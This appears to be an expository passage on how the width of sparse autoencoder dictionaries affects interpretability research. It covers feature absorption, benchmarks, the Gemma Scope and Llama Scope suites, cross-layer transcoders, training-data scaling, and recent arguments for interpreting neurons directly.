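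Explanations also become harder to check as latents become more specific. One latent from earlier work activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly on a popular automated measure because it covered every case where the latent was active, and the measure gave little weight to false alarms. This mistake is more likely with narrow latents, so high scores for a very large dictionary may overstate its interpretability.

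### Measures that worsen with width

Later researchers found that some properties get worse as dictionaries widen. The clearest case is feature absorption, which causes the unreliable splitting that Chanin and colleagues reported in September 2024. They studied Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope release. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction.

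The sparsity objective favors this arrangement because describing "short" with both a general latent and a specific one takes two active latents, while one is enough if the specific latent also carries the first-letter information. The researchers confirmed that the model was using this information. Deleting the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter by far more than deleting any other latent, and the effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent.

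Chanin and colleagues isolated the cause of absorption in an experiment with four synthetic features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. It also appeared in TopK SAEs trained on another open model, so OpenAI's design does not prevent it.

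Absorption was more common in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common at higher sparsity. A wider dictionary probably has more word-specific latents that can take over part of a general latent's role. Because of absorption, a latent used as a detector, for example of deception, may fail on particular cases without any visible sign. The measurements cover only first-letter spelling, and they probably understate absorption on that task because they count only cases where a single latent clearly takes over.

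For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. Wider dictionaries generally reconstructed the model's behaviour better, and their latents were easier for a language model to explain. But absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents at several levels at once. The Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,000 to about a million latents, showed the same split between improving and worsening measures.

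Most designs also scored worse as width increased on spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether an SAE keeps separate concepts in separate latents. The test starts with a classifier trained on biased data in which, say, every professor is male and every nurse is female. Deleting the few latents most associated with gender should leave a classifier that classifies by profession alone.

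Part of the decline may reflect too little training. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, but by OpenAI's exponent a dictionary 16 times larger needs about six times as many tokens to converge. The SCR test is also doubtful. David Chanin, who worked on both the absorption study and SAEBench, later audited the benchmark's general measures of quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). On synthetic data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 latents, SCR scores fell as training progressed, and so did scores on targeted probe perturbation, a related test on which wider Gemma Scope SAEs had also done worse. Chanin advised against using either test. The audit did not cover absorption, so absorption is the better evidence that widening a dictionary can do harm.

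### Curved features

In an online discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of its authors said that SAEs might not capture circular features efficiently. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Four latents are enough to cover the circle's plane, but the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens more, each active on a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling. For points on higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

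Their model assumes that every latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions, although they note that absorption violates this. Tiling takes over when β, the exponent for the loss on a manifold, is below α, the exponent for the rarity of features. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of latents. If β is 0.05 and α is 0.5, ten times as many latents find about five times as many features. Total loss still follows a power law, with the smaller of the two exponents. A smooth scaling curve like GPT-4's is therefore not enough to tell whether the extra latents are finding new features or tiling old ones.

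There is little evidence on the real values of α and β. The spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues suggested an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how latent frequencies decline in Gemma Scope SAEs. But in their formula frequency falls as i^−(1+α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative, which is impossible in their model. They also used the scaling laws of language models to estimate α at 0.07 to 0.34, but called this estimate highly speculative.

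Other experiments by Michaud and colleagues gave some evidence against tiling. On artificial manifolds whose points varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension. They considered this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not disrupt scaling in practice. They also looked for nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope, since tiling should produce many of them, and found no large group. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents that were almost parallel to a neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead. An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 had a substantial share of nearly parallel latents, which could be tiling or duplicates. Michaud and colleagues presented their work mainly as a way of framing the question.

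## Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and later releases

The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries each covered one layer of a proprietary model. Outside researchers could not easily build on them, and researchers cannot use a dictionary for one layer to trace how a concept develops through the network. From July 2024, the largest open projects instead trained many moderately sized dictionaries to cover every layer of a model whose weights anyone can download.

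### Open suites for every layer

Google DeepMind released the first of these suites, Gemma Scope, on 31 July 2024. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B). At each of these positions, the 2B model has dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, and the 9B model has 16,384 and 131,072. Only three layers of each model have a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents.

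| Suite | Released | Subject models | SAEs | Dictionary sizes | SAE parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Over 400, or over 2,000 counting every sparsity level | 16K to 1M | Hundreds of billions |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 32K and 128K | About 170 billion |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | About 4,500, plus transcoders and extra sizes at some layers | 16K to 1M | Over 1 trillion, including transcoders |

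The SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues list have about 34 million latents in total, counting one SAE for each position and width. The largest Sonnet dictionary has almost exactly as many, all at a single layer. The Gemma Scope total probably includes many concepts several times, because the same concept can appear at neighbouring layers and in dictionaries of different widths.

The Gemma Scope suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Eight billion activation vectors from one position in the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing them for weeks cost far less than running the model again. A 131,072-latent SAE processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, so 8 billion activations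 would take about a day.

The SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay unchanged. The sparsity penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values, so it does not shrink those values as an L1 penalty does. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, but Lieberum and colleagues thought it plausible that some of the extra latents stood for frequent combinations of existing features. To help others study this, they released dictionaries of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, at one middle layer of each of the two smaller models.

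*Llama Scope* (2024) covers all 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at four positions each, with two dictionary sizes. The total is

128 × 32,768 + 128 × 131,072 = 20,971,520 latents.

The largest individual dictionaries in Llama Scope have 131,072 latents, the same number as one that Anthropic trained on a one-layer model in 2023. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so their expansion factor is 32, compared with 256 for Anthropic's dictionary.

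With about 50 latents active per token, the wider Llama dictionaries reconstructed activations better than the narrower ones. Llama Scope also compared latents for wars, pandemics and other disasters to see whether the wider dictionaries had learned anything new. One latent in the wider dictionary activated only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrower dictionary covered historical movements in general. Llama Scope describes the Brexit latent as an entirely new feature, but it could equally be a split of the general one. The paper's interpretability ratings do not show whether wider dictionaries are more interpretable, because all 768 rated latents came from the narrower dictionaries. In a manual check, about 10% of the latents examined had no discernible meaning.

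Gemma Scope 2, released on 19 December 2025, covers the pretrained and chat versions of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 latents at every layer, and residual-stream dictionaries of up to about a million latents at four layers per model. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. Compared with the 2024 suite, the smallest dictionary at each layer stayed the same size and the larger one grew two- to fourfold, but the maximum remained about a million latents. The extra effort went mainly into more models, chat versions and tools that connect layers. The team also used Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption.

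### Dictionaries that span layers

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents describe what the layer computes. In a cross-layer transcoder, which covers the whole model, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One latent can therefore represent a feature that persists through ten layers, whereas ten separate SAEs might each need their own latent for it.

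Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), with a reported total of about 30 million latents. That total covers all of Haiku's layers, while the largest Sonnet dictionary has 34 million latents for a single layer. Anthropic has not published Haiku's number of layers, but if there were 30, the average would be a million latents per layer, about the size of the smallest Sonnet dictionary. The sizes are also hard to compare because the Sonnet SAE reconstructs the residual stream, while the transcoder predicts MLP outputs.

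Cross-layer latents also need more parameters, because each one has a separate output direction for every layer it can write to. At a fixed number of latents per layer, the parameter count therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. In a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 3 1B, a latent has 13.5 output directions on average. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

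Compared with ordinary transcoders, cross-layer transcoders give simpler explanations of a prediction. McDougall and colleagues used them to build attribution graphs, which show the latents that contributed to an output and the links between them. On an example prompt, the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

### A trillion-parameter subject model

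*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the AI company Goodfire, describes training an SAE on one layer of a larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which is open and has a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers collected 3 billion activations, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. A group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such groups could collect all the activations in six hours. The engineers then used the SAE's latents to steer the model while it was reasoning.

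Goodfire's account does not give the dictionary's size. OpenAI used about 2,400 training tokens per latent for GPT-4, and at that ratio 3 billion activations would be enough for about 1.25 million latents. No later dictionary described here has a published size above the 34 million latents of May 2024.

### Returns on width at different layers

OpenAI had fitted its joint scaling law at a single layer of GPT-4. The open suites made it possible to repeat the exercise at every layer of a model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope, covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models (26 in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B). For each layer they fitted a simplified form of OpenAI's law, without the irreducible loss:

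ln(error) = a + b ln n + c ln k + d ln n ln k

At a given k, the error then falls as n^−α, where α = −(b + d ln k). For GPT-4, OpenAI's coefficients give α = 0.181 at k = 50. In both Gemma models, α was high in the early layers, dropped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, the depth at which OpenAI had trained its SAEs. Both peaks were within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. OpenAI may therefore have taken its measurements at one of the layers where widening an SAE reduces error the most.

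An eightfold increase in width cuts the error by about 31% if α is 0.181, but by only 17% if α is half that.

Zaher and colleagues linked the differences to the shape of the set of activations at each layer. They measured the set's curvature and its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a point can move while staying in the set. Curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in α across the layers of the 9B model. Because shape changes with depth, they also compared the two as predictors of α on blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit. Models using both shape measures did better than every model using depth alone.

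The team trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, choosing dimension and curvature independently to separate the two measures. On surfaces of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as width increased, and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Curvature may therefore be a source of the irreducible loss in OpenAI's law. Gao and colleagues had tentatively attributed that loss to unstructured noise.

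The evidence on real models is weaker because most layers had dictionaries of only two widths. Google DeepMind also trained the 16,384-latent dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and most of the wider ones on 8 billion, so part of the apparent benefit of width may come from the extra data. Zaher and colleagues could estimate an irreducible loss at only six layers. Within each model, these estimates increased with curvature and intrinsic dimension, as expected.

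### The data a larger dictionary needs

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many different activations an SAE needs if training can reuse them. They ran 96 experiments on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with four dictionary sizes, three training budgets and eight amounts of unique data. Runs with the same budget processed the same total number of activations, but some used each activation once and others repeated a small set up to 128 times.

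Explained variance rose quickly as the amount of unique data grew, then levelled off. The researchers looked for the smallest tested amount that came within half a percentage point of the best result. At the largest budget, 1.28 billion activations, that amount doubled each time the dictionary doubled:

| Dictionary size | Best explained variance | Unique activations needed | Saving in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
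| 16K | 65.3% | 20 million | 64 times |
| 32K | 68.1% | 40 million | 32 times |
| 64K | 70.3% | 80 million | 16 times |
| 128K | 72.0% | 160 million | 8 times |

The true thresholds may be lower, since each tested amount was double the previous one. Across all budgets, reuse cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. For the smallest dictionary at the largest budget, storage fell from 9.5 tebibytes to about 153 gibibytes. Reuse does not reduce the compute needed to train the SAE itself, because the SAE still processes the same total number of activations.

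Koriagin and colleagues described the value of repetition with an effective amount of data:

N_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of unique activations, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. In the fit, R* is about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest, so larger dictionaries benefit from fewer repeats. The fitted law caps explained variance at 76%, regardless of dictionary size or amount of data. That corresponds to an irreducible loss of 0.24 at k = 32, close to the 0.20 in OpenAI's law for GPT-4.

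The results work out to roughly 1,200 unique activations per latent. At that rate, a dictionary of 16.8 million latents would need about 20 billion, half as many as the tokens OpenAI used for its GPT-4 autoencoder. Reuse might therefore have saved OpenAI little, though this extrapolates to a different model and to a dictionary 128 times larger than any in the experiments. The experiments also used one run per setting, so they do not show how much results vary by chance. Absorption increased with the amount of unique data in two of the three dictionary sizes the team tested for it, so reconstruction alone was not a complete measure of quality.

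### Why width stopped growing

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those seen in training. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues repeated this in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, writing that they had become less excited about new SAE designs and were more interested in circuits and practical tasks. They still hoped that the new suite would be useful.

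Other researchers also had disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with simple alternatives on tasks that included finding spurious correlations and low-quality data. The alternatives did about as well, though the paper did not rule out that SAEs help with other tasks. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. This matters because better reconstruction is the most consistent benefit of wider SAEs.

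*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Koriagin and colleagues' largest dictionary explained a similar share of the variance on Llama, but nobody can check what share of Llama's true features it found.

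These explanations concern SAEs in general. The computing resources required were probably one reason that width in particular stopped growing, though this is an inference. Under OpenAI's law, a large cut in error takes many times more latents, and the same resources can cover many layers at a moderate width. Wide dictionaries also take more computation to use. Google DeepMind recommends 262,144 latents to most users of Gemma Scope 2, but suggests that those tracing circuits may prefer 16,384 because the computation can grow very large.

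### The return to neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that a dictionary might be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued more broadly against the superposition hypothesis, which had originally motivated SAEs. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

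A classic example of uninterpretable neurons came from the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes the problem to the model's architecture and to weak interpretability tools. After later architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He argues that most neurons in language models are understandable too, so researchers can study the network itself instead of training a second model to approximate it.

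Shone and Dunlap found evidence for part of this view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November 2026. They looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as at the inputs that activate it. One neuron in a Llama model activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

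This is relevant to Bricken and colleagues' finding that neurons in a one-layer model were much harder to interpret than SAE latents. They judged neurons by the texts that activated them, and a neuron like the "John" neuron would look incoherent by that test. The newer results also come from different models, so they do not show that the old ratings were wrong.

If neurons are good enough to use in place of latents, the model's architecture fixes the size of the dictionary. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, compared with 21 million latents in Llama Scope. But an explanation may have to include many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended a test from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The test measures how many neurons a model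 must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

These arguments for neurons date from 2026, so they cannot explain why autoencoder width stopped growing in 2024. They do give researchers a reason not to start increasing it again.

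### The remaining case for large dictionaries

The main argument for wider dictionaries is still that they can capture rare concepts. The frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found implies that a dictionary with a million live latents is unlikely to have one for a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens. Someone searching for an unusual behaviour might need such a latent. Linear probes need less compute, but they are an option only when the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples.

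Neurons need no labels either, but they do not yet replace trained tools in every task. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study does not establish whether neurons could replace a very large dictionary in a search for rare concepts.

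Some drawbacks of width have also become smaller. Reusing activations reduces the storage needed, and Matryoshka training reduces absorption. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs performed better and that width did not significantly affect how interpretable the latents were, though they only tested SAEs with up to about a million latents. Researchers also still use the open suites. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model.
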